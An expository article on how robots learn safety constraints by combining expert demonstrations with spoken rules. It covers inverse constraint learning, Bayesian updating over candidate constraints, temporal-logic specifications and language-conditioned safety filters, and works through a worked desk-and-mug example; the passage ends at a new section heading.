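# Combining language and demonstrations to work out what an agent must not do

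## Why a demonstration or a stated rule alone leaves a constraint open

Constraint learning is the study of how a robot or other agent can work out which conditions its behaviour must never violate. The evidence usually comes from a person, who demonstrates acceptable behaviour, states a rule in words, or does both. Either kind of evidence alone fits several possible rules. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, in an arc around an open laptop with a colleague sitting beside it. The person may have wanted to keep liquid away from the laptop or a hot drink away from the colleague. She may also just prefer curved, unhurried motion, with nothing on the desk off limits. If the laptop is gone another day but the colleague is still there, the right path depends on which explanation is correct.

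A constraint is a condition that an agent's behaviour must never violate, whatever its task. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent does its task. The agent can accept less reward at one moment to get more at another, but it can't trade off a constraint in this way. Control engineers often use cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task, and a demonstration is a trajectory that an expert provides as an example of acceptable behaviour. Candidate constraints are those still consistent with all the evidence so far. After the mug demonstration, "no liquids near laptops" and "no hot drinks near people" are both candidates. The empty constraint, which forbids nothing, is also a candidate, because the expert may simply prefer curved paths.

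### Inferring what the expert avoided

Inverse constraint learning infers unknown constraints from the behaviour of an expert who obeys them. It relies on cases where the expert passed up a better option. If the expert wanted a short path but went around the desk when going straight across it was shorter, something must have ruled out the straight path.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a procedure. The learner starts with the demonstrations, the cost the expert was minimising, and the known limits on how the system moves, which controls it can apply, and where it starts and ends. It then searches for trajectories that respect these limits and cost less than the demonstration. An expert who minimises cost would have taken one of these trajectories unless an unknown constraint ruled them out, so the learner labels them all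 unsafe. Finally, it divides the space into cells and looks for ways to mark cells as forbidden. If O(z) is 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for a permitted one, the sum of O(z) over the cells of a demonstration must be 0, and the sum over the cells of each lower-cost trajectory must be at least 1. Any marking that meets both conditions is a candidate constraint.

A small example in the same paper shows how much the inferred violations narrow the set of possible constraints. The world is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Any set of cells could be forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) candidate regions before any evidence. The expert then gives four demonstrations of shortest paths between different points. The counts below show how many candidates remain.

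| Demonstrations so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using safe trajectories only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Adding inferred unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The four demonstrations passed through 17 cells, leaving 8 that could each be safe or unsafe, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Comparing the demonstrations with more efficient paths reduces these to 3. It cannot narrow them further, because the three differ in only two cells, and no task on this grid has a more efficient path that passes through just one of the two.

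A long trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective is weak evidence, because it shows only that at least one state along it is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch. If only one state differs from the known safe path, that state must be the forbidden one. The learner can prove states unsafe only in the outer layer of the forbidden region, no deeper than the system can travel in one time step, because any trajectory that goes further in has already crossed other forbidden states. If the expert travelled in a straight line and the objective is to minimize path length, no shorter path exists and the learner finds out nothing.

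Grids become impractical when a system has many dimensions. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the cell-marking with two alternating steps. First, the learner finds the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward under its current guess at the constraint. Then it revises the guess to penalise that policy as heavily as possible relative to the expert. Formally, it chooses the c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the policies so far, where J(π, c) is the expected total of the constraint penalty c under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. Repeating these steps yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert, while its violation of the true constraint shrinks towards the expert's level. The proof covers only the policy's behaviour, so c may not match the rule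 the expert had in mind.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) apply the same logic in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They use safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves, then use the model to generate trajectories that are close to the expert's but earn a higher reward. These trajectories serve as the unsafe examples, so no machine has to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. The paper's main method still assumes the reward is known.

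### What safe behaviour cannot settle

Demonstrations from a careful expert contain no violations. Two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well, and Kim and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to choose between them. The theory of language learning has a precise version of this problem.

A formal language is a set of strings, and in 1967 Gold asked whether a learner who sees only strings from an unknown language can identify it. Every string in the language eventually appears, and the learner guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and are right. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, this is impossible even for the regular languages, the class that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. If an informant also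 tells the learner which strings are outside the language, the much larger class of context-sensitive languages becomes learnable.

As *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* states the theorem, no class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language is learnable from positive examples. A learner that can identify every finite language, when repeatedly shown the same few strings of the infinite language, must eventually settle on exactly that finite set. If one more string is added and the process is repeated, it must settle on the larger set, and so on, so it never settles on the infinite language. The theorem does not cover every infinite family of languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites the "pattern languages", which Angluin showed to be identifiable from positive examples alone. The theorem is therefore overstated when people summarise it, as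 they sometimes do, as "no non-trivial class of languages is learnable from positive examples". The same paper notes that positive examples are weak because, once a learner guesses a language that is too large, no further example can contradict it.

A constraint is the set of trajectories it permits, and a demonstration is one member of that set, so no number of safe demonstrations can rule out a guess that permits too much. Inverse constraint learning addresses this by inferring negative examples from the expert's choices, but these examples are only as good as the assumption that the expert chose well. Chou and colleagues had to relax that assumption for people steering a simulated car. They treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the human's path. Above that threshold, the probability that the path was unsafe fell, reaching zero when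 its cost equalled the human's.

The reward is a second source of doubt. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, say it is difficult to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both, so they assume the reward is known. In the mug example, if the person moved in an arc because it was smoother, a learner that wrongly believes she wanted the shortest path will read the arc as proof of a forbidden zone on the desk that does not exist.

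Treating a constraint as part of the reward can be dangerous. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward to demonstrations in a grid world where a robot had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. The learned reward led to good behaviour on the original map. The researchers then removed one charging tile without changing the reward. The path with the highest total reward now ran through the lava, because the penalty for touching lava was outweighed by the reward gained by crossing it.

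Some methods try to learn both at once. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use the conditions that hold wherever small changes cannot improve a trajectory. In simplified form, if g ≤ 0 marks the permitted region, these are

∇cost + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0.

If the expert stops where moving further would still lower the cost, λ must be positive and g must be zero, so the expert has reached the edge of the forbidden region. When the cost is also unknown, both terms of the equation contain unknowns, and a different cost paired with a different boundary may satisfy it just as well. The method narrows the possibilities by assuming a family of shapes for each. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead uses differences among experts. It groups their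 trajectories, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This helps to separate one driver's habits from traffic rules, but a preference that every expert shared would still be hard to tell from a rule.

A learner can also forbid everything the expert did not do, and no safe demonstration will ever contradict that rule. This is a practical problem as well as a logical one, because many reinforcement-learning methods keep some randomness in the policy, so the learner occasionally visits every reachable state. Penalising all the states the expert missed is then the easiest way to distinguish the learner from the expert. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately accept a form of this caution. They confine the agent to mixtures of behaviour already shown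 to be safe, which lets them work without knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited in this way may do very badly on a task nobody has demonstrated.

### How far more tasks help

An expert who performs several tasks in the same place visits more of it, which shows the learner that more states are allowed. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through at a penalty. The learner had to infer where the walls were from expert runs on ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. When trained on a single task, it inferred enough nonexistent walls to block more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards also failed. One constraint trained on all ten tasks together was close to the real maze. The experts were programs trained on the true constraint, so the result is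 weak evidence about human demonstrators, who are less consistent.

Identifying a constraint exactly would take far more data than this. The paper's condition requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each at the limit of what the constraint allows. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400. Fewer tasks are enough for a weaker guarantee that the agent will be about as safe as the expert on average, if new tasks resemble the old ones. But this does not ensure that the agent obeys the constraint every time, as it is supposed to.

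Demonstrations of more tasks also leave one ambiguity unresolved. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which failure has happened from the larger set in which it has become inevitable. A car one metre from a tree at high speed has not crashed yet, but it will, and a safe driver avoids that position too. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot separate "do not hit the tree" from "do not be in a state from which you will hit the tree". Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and for a single task, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set. The ambiguity does not depend on the reward, so further tasks with the same car will not remove it. Because the larger set depends on the brakes and steering, a constraint learned from one vehicle may be too strict for a nimbler one and too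 lax for a heavier one.

### What a stated rule leaves out

Language can rule things out directly, which safe demonstrations never do, but it has gaps too. A person can give a description, which states the rule or task before or together with a demonstration, or a correction, which is a statement responding to something the agent is doing or has just done. The agent can also ask a clarifying question to choose between candidate constraints. In experiments, a simulated user, which is a program that knows the true rule, may answer in place of a person.

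A stated rule often leaves out its object. "Stay away", called out as the mug crosses the desk, might refer to the laptop, the colleague or a stack of papers. This is ambiguity. The phrase has several separate readings, usually a short list, and an answer to "away from what?" is enough to choose among them. "Don't bring the mug close to the laptop" names its object but is vague, because "close" has borderline cases. Two centimetres is close and a metre is not, but people may disagree or have no opinion about twenty centimetres. Vagueness leaves a continuous range of candidate constraints, and asking which laptop the speaker means will not narrow it. The learner needs grounding, a connection between the word and the measurable states or trajectories it applies to. For "close", that means something like a threshold distance, which demonstrations can help to set.

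Even a numerical rule can have two readings. Gaurav and colleagues give the example of an instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy. It could mean that no single run can exceed 3 units, which is a constraint in the strict sense. It could also mean that runs can't exceed 3 units on average, so a run that uses 5 is acceptable if others use less. Their method learns this second kind, which they call a soft constraint.

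Speakers also leave out exceptions, so their instructions forbid too much when taken literally. A driving instructor who says "stay in your lane" does not add "unless there has been an accident in it", and an owner who wants liquids kept away from the laptop may still expect the robot to hand a glass to the person typing on it.

The hardest omission to notice is a rule that nobody states. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if the friend broke plates along the way, but you would never think to mention it, because any human helper already understands. A household robot may not, and nothing in the instruction "make toast" shows that a rule is missing. Other rules are easy to state but hard to apply. Qadri and colleagues mention an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain on which it would flip over. The vehicle cannot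 follow this rule unless it can recognise such terrain from its sensors.

### Writing a rule down exactly

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences. It adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, use the standard letters G for "globally", meaning always, and F for "eventually"; U stands for "until". Three short rules for a mobile robot look like this:

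- G ¬water: the robot is always out of the water.
- F charger: the robot is eventually at the charger.
- ¬charger U dry: the robot is not at the charger until it is dry.

The "until" formula is slightly stricter than the English rule. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) defines the operator to require that its second part eventually come true, so a robot that stays wet forever violates the formula even if it never goes near the charger. The formula also allows behavior that a speaker probably wants to rule out, because a robot that starts out dry satisfies it at the first step and may then fall in the water and charge while wet.

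Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed the stronger version for their grid world, where a robot may enter water but must then cross a drying tile before it recharges. Their formula uses operators that refer to the past. It requires that whenever the robot is on a charging tile and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last stood on a drying tile. "Don't charge until you're dry" could describe either formula, but only the stronger one covers a robot that gets wet halfway through.

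A formula is neither ambiguous nor vague once its basic terms are grounded, but demonstrations do not determine which formula to write. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls learning such formulas from positive examples alone inherently ill-posed, since the smallest formula that fits any set of examples is "true", which every trajectory satisfies. It describes one remedy, which is to look for the most specific formula below a fixed size, so that no other formula within that limit both fits the examples and implies it. Without the limit, a formula could list the demonstrations and forbid everything else.

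Suppose the expert walks around the water and reaches the charger without getting wet. This demonstration fits both "never enter the water" and "dry off before charging". A distinguishing example is a trajectory that one candidate constraint permits and another forbids. Here, the robot would wade through the water, cross the drying tile and then charge. An expert with a short dry path has no reason to demonstrate this, but a person who knows the rule can say in one sentence whether it is allowed.

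## How words and behaviour jointly narrow the possible constraints

A demonstration and a sentence usually rule out different candidate constraints, so a learner can often rule out more with both than with either alone. It can combine them by strict elimination or Bayesian updating.

Under strict elimination, the learner lists the candidate constraints and crosses out every one that forbids a demonstrated trajectory or makes the sentence false. The same constraints remain whatever order the evidence arrives in. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) applies this idea to demonstrations. Its learner keeps all the constraints that fit them, labels a state "guaranteed safe" or "guaranteed unsafe" only when that label holds under every remaining constraint, and leaves the other states undecided.

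Bayesian updating gives each candidate a probability:

P(C | D, u) ∝ P(C) × P(D | C) × P(u | C, D)

Here C is a candidate constraint, D is the demonstrations and u is the person's utterance. The symbol ∝ means that the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(C) is the prior, the probability of C before any evidence. P(D | C) is the probability that an expert who obeyed C would have given these demonstrations. P(u | C, D) is the probability that a person who had C in mind and had given these demonstrations would have said u. A zero in any of these factors permanently rules out the candidate. Strict elimination considers only whether each factor is zero.

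The last factor contains D because people adapt what they say to what they have just shown. Someone who has steered a mug around both a laptop and a colleague may mention only the one she thinks the robot could miss. A simpler model drops this dependence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper about learning rewards, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) multiply the probabilities of different kinds of feedback, assuming each is independent of the others once the reward is fixed. They also point out that this product leaves out the evidence in a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it in words.

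### Giving a demonstration a probability

To put a number on P(D | C), the learner needs a model of how experts choose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built theirs on the principle of maximum entropy. In this setting the principle amounts to assuming as little as possible about the expert beyond two things: she obeys the constraint, and she is more likely to pick a trajectory the more reward it earns. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ),

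P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 if it does not.

Dividing by Z(C), the sum of exp(βR) over all the trajectories that C permits, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how closely the expert follows the reward. At β = 0 she picks at random among the permitted trajectories, and when β is large she almost always picks the one with the highest reward. For several independent demonstrations, the learner multiplies their probabilities. A low-reward trajectory, such as a detour, still has some probability, but a single state that C forbids makes the probability zero.

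If two candidates both permit the demonstrations, the one that forbids more has the smaller Z, so it makes the demonstrations more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the original set of trajectories without removing any that the expert demonstrated. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) calls this preference for restrictive hypotheses the size principle and applies it to temporal-logic formulas made of clauses joined by "and". The method treats all 2ᴺ combinations of true and false for a formula's N clauses as equally likely, so a demonstration is less likely to satisfy ten clauses by chance than two. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also start from maximum entropy to find the most probable rule in a large pool of rules about whole trajectories.

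Without a limit on the candidates, the size principle selects the rule that forbids everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry mention that the learner can avoid this by considering only a library of plausible constraints or by subtracting a penalty for size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this penalty as α|C|, where α is the penalty for each prohibition. In the Bayesian formula, the penalty is a prior that favours small sets of prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry's own method adds prohibitions one at a time. At each step it picks the single state, action or feature whose prohibition removes the most remaining probability, and it stops when another prohibition would hardly bring the predicted behaviour closer to the demonstrated behaviour. The method always removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same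 size would remove.

The first test used a grid of 81 cells and 100 simulated demonstrations. The method found only real constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents travelling from the bottom left to the bottom right would rarely have made that move anyway, so its absence was unsurprising. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, the method reproduced the observed behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

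In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. This is a better test than the simulated one because real people do not follow the model exactly, but a single large obstacle in an empty space is close to the easiest case.

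The sentence "never move diagonally up and left" would have supplied the ban that the method missed on the grid, no matter how rarely the agents would have made that move.

### Eight routes across a desk

In an invented example, a robot can carry the mug across the desk by eight equally good routes. Two pass near neither the laptop nor the colleague, two near only the laptop, two near only the colleague, and two near both. There are four candidate constraints, equally likely at first: no constraint, keep away from the laptop, keep away from the colleague, and keep away from both.

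The person first demonstrates a wide route that goes near neither the laptop nor the colleague. With no constraint, she could have chosen any of eight routes, so the probability of this one would be 1/8. A ban on going near only the laptop or only the colleague leaves four routes, which raises the probability to 1/4. A ban on both leaves two routes, which raises it to 1/2. Scaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives 1/9 for no constraint, 2/9 for each single ban and 4/9 for the ban on both.

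Then she says "Stay away from the laptop." Suppose the probability that she says this is 0.8 if only the laptop is off limits, 0.2 if both are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by these probabilities and scaling again gives 2/3 for the laptop alone and 1/3 for both. Finally, she demonstrates a second route that passes near the colleague but not the laptop, which leaves only the laptop ban.

| Evidence | No constraint | Laptop | Colleague | Both |
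|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wide route | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Sentence | 0 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Wide route and sentence | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Wide route and route past colleague | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both routes and sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The learner gives the laptop ban a probability of 4/5 whether it has only the two demonstrations or only the sentence. The demonstrations alone leave open the possibility that there is no rule at all, which the sentence rules out. The sentence alone doesn't settle whether the colleague is off limits as well, but the demonstrations show that the colleague is not.

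If the learner has already heard the sentence, the wide route on its own lowers the probability of the laptop ban from 4/5 to 2/3, because this demonstration fits the broader ban better. A new piece of evidence can therefore move the learner slightly further from the truth, even when the person is honest and careful.

Strict elimination reaches the same conclusion. The wide route eliminates nothing, since all four candidates permit it. The sentence leaves two candidates, and the route past the colleague leaves one. Without the sentence, elimination could never distinguish the laptop ban from no constraint, because every route the laptop ban permits is also permitted with no constraint. Bayesian updating can distinguish them gradually, because each demonstration that avoids the laptop doubles the odds in favour of a ban. After ten such demonstrations, at least one of them near the colleague,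 the odds are 1,024 to 1.

Those odds depend on the routes being equally good. If routes near the laptop were awkward for some other reason, avoiding them would be weak evidence of a laptop ban. If the two routes that pass only the laptop were more attractive, each with four times the weight of any other route, avoiding them would be stronger evidence. Observing the wide route would then make the laptop ban two and a half times as probable as the colleague ban, instead of equally probable.

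The prior matters as much. A learner might assume that broad bans are rare and halve a candidate's prior for each object it forbids. After the wide route, all four candidates then have probability 1/4, because the prior cancels the size principle.

"Stay away from the laptop" is literally true whether only the laptop is off limits or the colleague is too. The sentence gets a probability of 0.2 under the broad ban, against 0.8 under the narrow one, because a person who wanted to protect both could have said so and usually would. If the learner gave it the same probability in both cases, the broad ban would keep the lead it had after the wide route, 2/3 to 1/3. Linguists call this kind of inference from what a speaker chose to say pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues model it by treating an utterance as a choice among the things the speaker could have said. Their example is the instruction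 "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys it, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have told it to.

### What has to be true for this to work

The case for combining the two kinds of evidence rests on three premises:

1. The demonstrated behaviour obeyed the true constraint.
2. The sentence is true of that constraint.
3. The true constraint is among the candidates.

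If all of these premises hold, no demonstration or sentence can rule out the true constraint, so under strict elimination more evidence can only shrink the set of candidates that contains it. Bayesian updating also requires the probabilities in the formula to be roughly right. Each premise can fail in ordinary circumstances.

Experts are sometimes careless. Suppose that only the laptop is off limits, but the expert takes a shortcut close to it on her second run. A learner without the sentence now wrongly assigns 4/5 to a ban on going near the colleague, and its calculations give no sign of the error. A learner that also has the sentence is left with no candidates, so it still can't identify the rule but can detect that something went wrong. Lowering β does not help, because that only loosens the assumption that the expert pursues the reward well. Scobee and Sastry say explicitly that their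 method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

Imperfect demonstrations can still help identify a constraint if a person ranks them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person rank groups of demonstrations that violate the constraint to different degrees, then infer the constraint from the ranking. The person must be able to recognise a bad demonstration, which is a weaker requirement than never producing one.

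A learner can misread even a careful expert if it is wrong about which options she had. Suppose a bag on the desk had blocked all four routes near the laptop, and the learner did not notice. The expert could choose only from the two wide routes and the two past the colleague. After seeing her take one of each, the learner should consider "no constraint" and "keep away from the laptop" equally likely, because she had the same four routes under both. Instead, it will assign a probability of 4/5 to the laptop ban. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied this kind of mistake in inferring rewards, using four simulated environments. It randomly varied the options a person really had and the options the robot assumed, then compared the robot's certainty with what it would have been under the correct assumption. Depending on how the two sets differed, the robot could become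 overconfident or underconfident. Some errors happened to help, because they pushed the robot towards the true reward.

A sentence can also misstate the rule it describes. It may be too loose, as when someone says "stay away from the laptop" but means "don't spill anything on it", and later carries a mug with a tight lid over the keyboard. It may be out of date, as when someone said it last week about a borrowed laptop that has since been returned, and the robot keeps avoiding whatever laptop is there now. Or it may leave out an exception, such as handing a glass to the person who is typing. In all these cases, the person's later behaviour follows the intended rule but contradicts the literal sentence. A learner can reduce the problem by recording when and where someone stated a rule, and by including candidate rules with common exceptions. But each exception adds more candidates, and enough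 exceptions can excuse any behaviour.

The true constraint may also be missing from the list because the learner has no way to represent it. If the rule is "no liquids near laptops" and the robot cannot tell a full mug from an empty one, a demonstration with an empty mug near the laptop will eliminate the ban on mugs near laptops. Bayesian updating hides this failure because it scales the probabilities of the listed candidates to add up to 1, so the least bad of the wrong candidates can end up with a probability close to 1.

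Language can add candidate constraints. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a robot built a map of a home from the shapes its camera detected. Such a map does not distinguish an expensive rug from the rest of the floor, so "Don't drive over the rug" adds a forbidden region that the robot could not have identified from geometry.

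Another missing candidate is a personal preference. A person may keep away from a colleague because an office rule requires it or because the two don't get along. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models human judgements about norms by treating norms and desires as possible causes of the same action and inferring both together. In this model, a norm is an influence that people in the same setting share, so a second person's demonstration can help the learner distinguish a norm from a personal preference in a way that another demonstration from the first person can't.

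### When words and behaviour conflict

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in at weak moments. Inferring her preference from her words alone gives high confidence in toast, while inferring it from her behaviour alone gives equally high confidence in cake, so at least one of these inferences is wrong.

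Multiplying the probabilities does not resolve this conflict between the two sources. Every possible reward function now has a very low probability under one source or the other, so the product is close to zero everywhere. Rescaling the product to total 1 then magnifies tiny differences in the tails of the two distributions, which nobody modelled carefully. The paper recommends falling back to a broader distribution that gives substantial weight to both sources.

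The paper's main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates one agent that follows Alice's words and another that follows her past choices. It mixes their trajectories in random proportions and fits a reward function to each mixture. The resulting rewards lead to behaviour in between the two. In theory, none of this behaviour scores lower on Alice's true reward than the worse of the two original agents. A more cautious variant also lets each feature's value come from either source separately, in case both are partly wrong.

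The two variants behave differently in a small simulated kitchen where a limited supply of flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. Both sources give pasta a small positive value, but one strongly favours cake and the other toast. The main method makes dough, which can still become either cake or toast. The cautious variant leaves the flour unused in case both sources are wrong about cake and toast and Alice would prefer pasta. Which is better depends on how far to trust the sources where they agree, and the paper presents this trade-off as unavoidable. Because the environment is so small, the experiment mostly illustrates the argument rather than testing it.

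Two simpler approaches are to add the two rewards, weighting how much each counts, or to use one as the prior for the other. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) compared these approaches for combining a reward that someone had specified with one that the robot had inferred from how people had left a room or other environment. They performed very similarly, with slight evidence that adding was more robust. With either approach, the two rewards could still conflict, and someone still had to choose the weight.

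Compromises like these suit rewards better than constraints. Giving Alice toast on half the days serves her tolerably under either theory, but if the agent is required to keep away from the laptop, doing so on only half its runs breaks the rule. When the learner cannot tell which of two constraints is true, the cautious response is to obey both until it finds out, as long as some acceptable route satisfies both.

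The desk example shows how hard and soft methods differ. Suppose the person demonstrates the wide route, says "Stay away from the laptop", and then passes close to the laptop. Strict elimination rules out every candidate constraint. For soft weighting, suppose the learner assumes that the expert ignores the constraint in one run out of ten, picking any of the eight routes at random, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of hearing the sentence when the laptop is not off limits. The probabilities are then 40 per cent for the colleague ban, 33 per cent for the laptop ban, 16 per cent for both and 11 per cent for no constraint. If the chance of a false sentence is 1 per cent instead, the laptop ban leads with 56 per cent and the colleague ban falls to 13 per cent.

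The soft learner still has candidates to compare, but which one ranks highest depends on two error rates that it probably had to guess. The hard learner needs no error rates, and an empty set clearly signals a problem, but a single slip can leave it unable to continue. A slip that does not empty the set is worse, because the learner permanently loses the true constraint without any warning. Jeon and colleagues show that the soft version approaches the hard one as β grows without bound, where the person's option must have been at least as good as every alternative. Methods that combine language with demonstrations choose between hard and soft treatment at different points. Masked IRL compares hard and soft masks for features that an instruction makes irrelevant, and L\*LM gives labelled examples priority over a language model's judgements.

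A robot can be unsure which constraint is the true one and still strictly avoid violating it. In the conflict above, a route past the laptop has roughly a 50 per cent chance of violating the true constraint, and a route past the colleague has about a 56 per cent chance. The two wide routes violate none of the four candidates. The robot can take one of those and ask its question later, or ask at once if both are blocked. For a constraint that the agent must never violate, this is a better use of the probabilities than acting on the most probable candidate.

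### The failure and the point of no return

Words and behaviour sometimes seem to conflict because they refer to different sets of states. A sentence such as "do not hit the wall" usually names only the failure itself, which control engineers call the failure set. Careful behaviour also avoids the states that inevitably lead to failure. Control engineers call this larger set, which includes the failure set, the backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues proved that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set when the learner is idealised.

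The first step of the proof is to show that the best behaviour is the same whether the expert must avoid the failure set or the tube. An expert avoiding the failure set never enters the tube, because failure is certain from there, and avoiding the tube also means avoiding the failure set, which lies inside it. The second step concerns an expert who behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube. The learner compares how often she and an unconstrained agent visit each state. She never visits states inside the tube, so the comparison identifies exactly those states as forbidden. With several tasks, the expert needs less randomness, because the tasks together cover more of the safe states.

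P(D | C) is the same for both rules over a long enough run, because they permit the same trajectories. More demonstrations therefore leave the rules' relative probability where the prior set it, and only the utterance, through P(u | C, D), can change it.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars that had to drive past a circular obstacle. One could turn and change speed sharply, and the other was sluggish. They trained an expert for each of roughly 200 pairs of starting points and goals, then ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations. For both cars, the inferred forbidden region resembled the calculated tube, though imperfectly, mainly because the demonstrations did not reach all of the safe states. For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle, so the method seemed to have recovered the obstacle itself. Many earlier studies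 used similarly agile systems, which may be why the difference between the tube and the obstacle went unnoticed.

The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. Suppose a learner watches this car and concludes that any car travelling at 10 m/s must stay at least 10 metres from a wall. A second car with worn brakes decelerates at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 metres. If it starts braking at the learned limit, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s. "Do not hit the wall" is still the right rule for the second car, as long as it calculates its own stopping distance.

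The learned limit fails here because the second car uses it as a signal to brake. If the car instead treats the learned region as somewhere it must never go, and plans with its own brakes in mind, it will start slowing down at 20 metres and be safe. Qadri and colleagues analyse this kind of use and find that it risks excessive caution, because the new vehicle must avoid both the old vehicle's tube and every state from which it could no longer avoid that tube. They suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which would approach the true failure set, but they have not tested this.

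A sentence gives the failure set directly, and the robot can then calculate the tube for its own body. In a system built by Santos and colleagues, a person says "Avoid the floormat and weights", a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text) draws a box around those objects in the camera image, and the robot projects the box onto its map of the floor. The robot then calculates the positions and headings from which it could no longer avoid that area. A safety controller takes over from the ordinary planner only when the robot is about to enter one of these states.

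The weak point is converting words into a forbidden area of floor. In a simulated home gym, the forbidden region covered 0.83 times the correct area when the command named the floormat and weights. When the command used "exercise station" instead, the region covered about four times the correct area and included most of the room. The calculation of unavoidable failure depended on the accuracy of this region, so vague wording made the robot very cautious. A few demonstrations across the rest of the room would have contradicted that interpretation, but the system could not use them.

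Santos and colleagues' robot has to redo the calculation whenever someone adds a rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single network that takes the rule as text, together with the camera image, and estimates how close the robot will come to breaking it. Their starting point is a recursive definition. If h(s) is negative when state s is already a failure, the safety value V is

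V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }.

A state is therefore safe only if it is not a failure now and at least one action leads to another safe state. The sentence determines h, and the way the robot moves determines which states its actions can lead to. When the network predicts that a proposed action is unsafe, the filter substitutes a similar action that the network predicts is safe. In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, the filter reduced violations and worked to some extent for new rules of the same kinds.

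To train and test such a system, the researchers still had to decide what counts as breaking a rule. When they evaluated vision-language models as judges of failure, they took "avoid this object" to prohibit touching, moving, tilting or toppling it, or spilling its contents, even if the robot does so by pushing something else into it. Someone who says "avoid the vase" may not mean all of that, and probably doesn't if she often nudges the vase aside with the back of her hand.

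## A description, a demonstration and questions to the user

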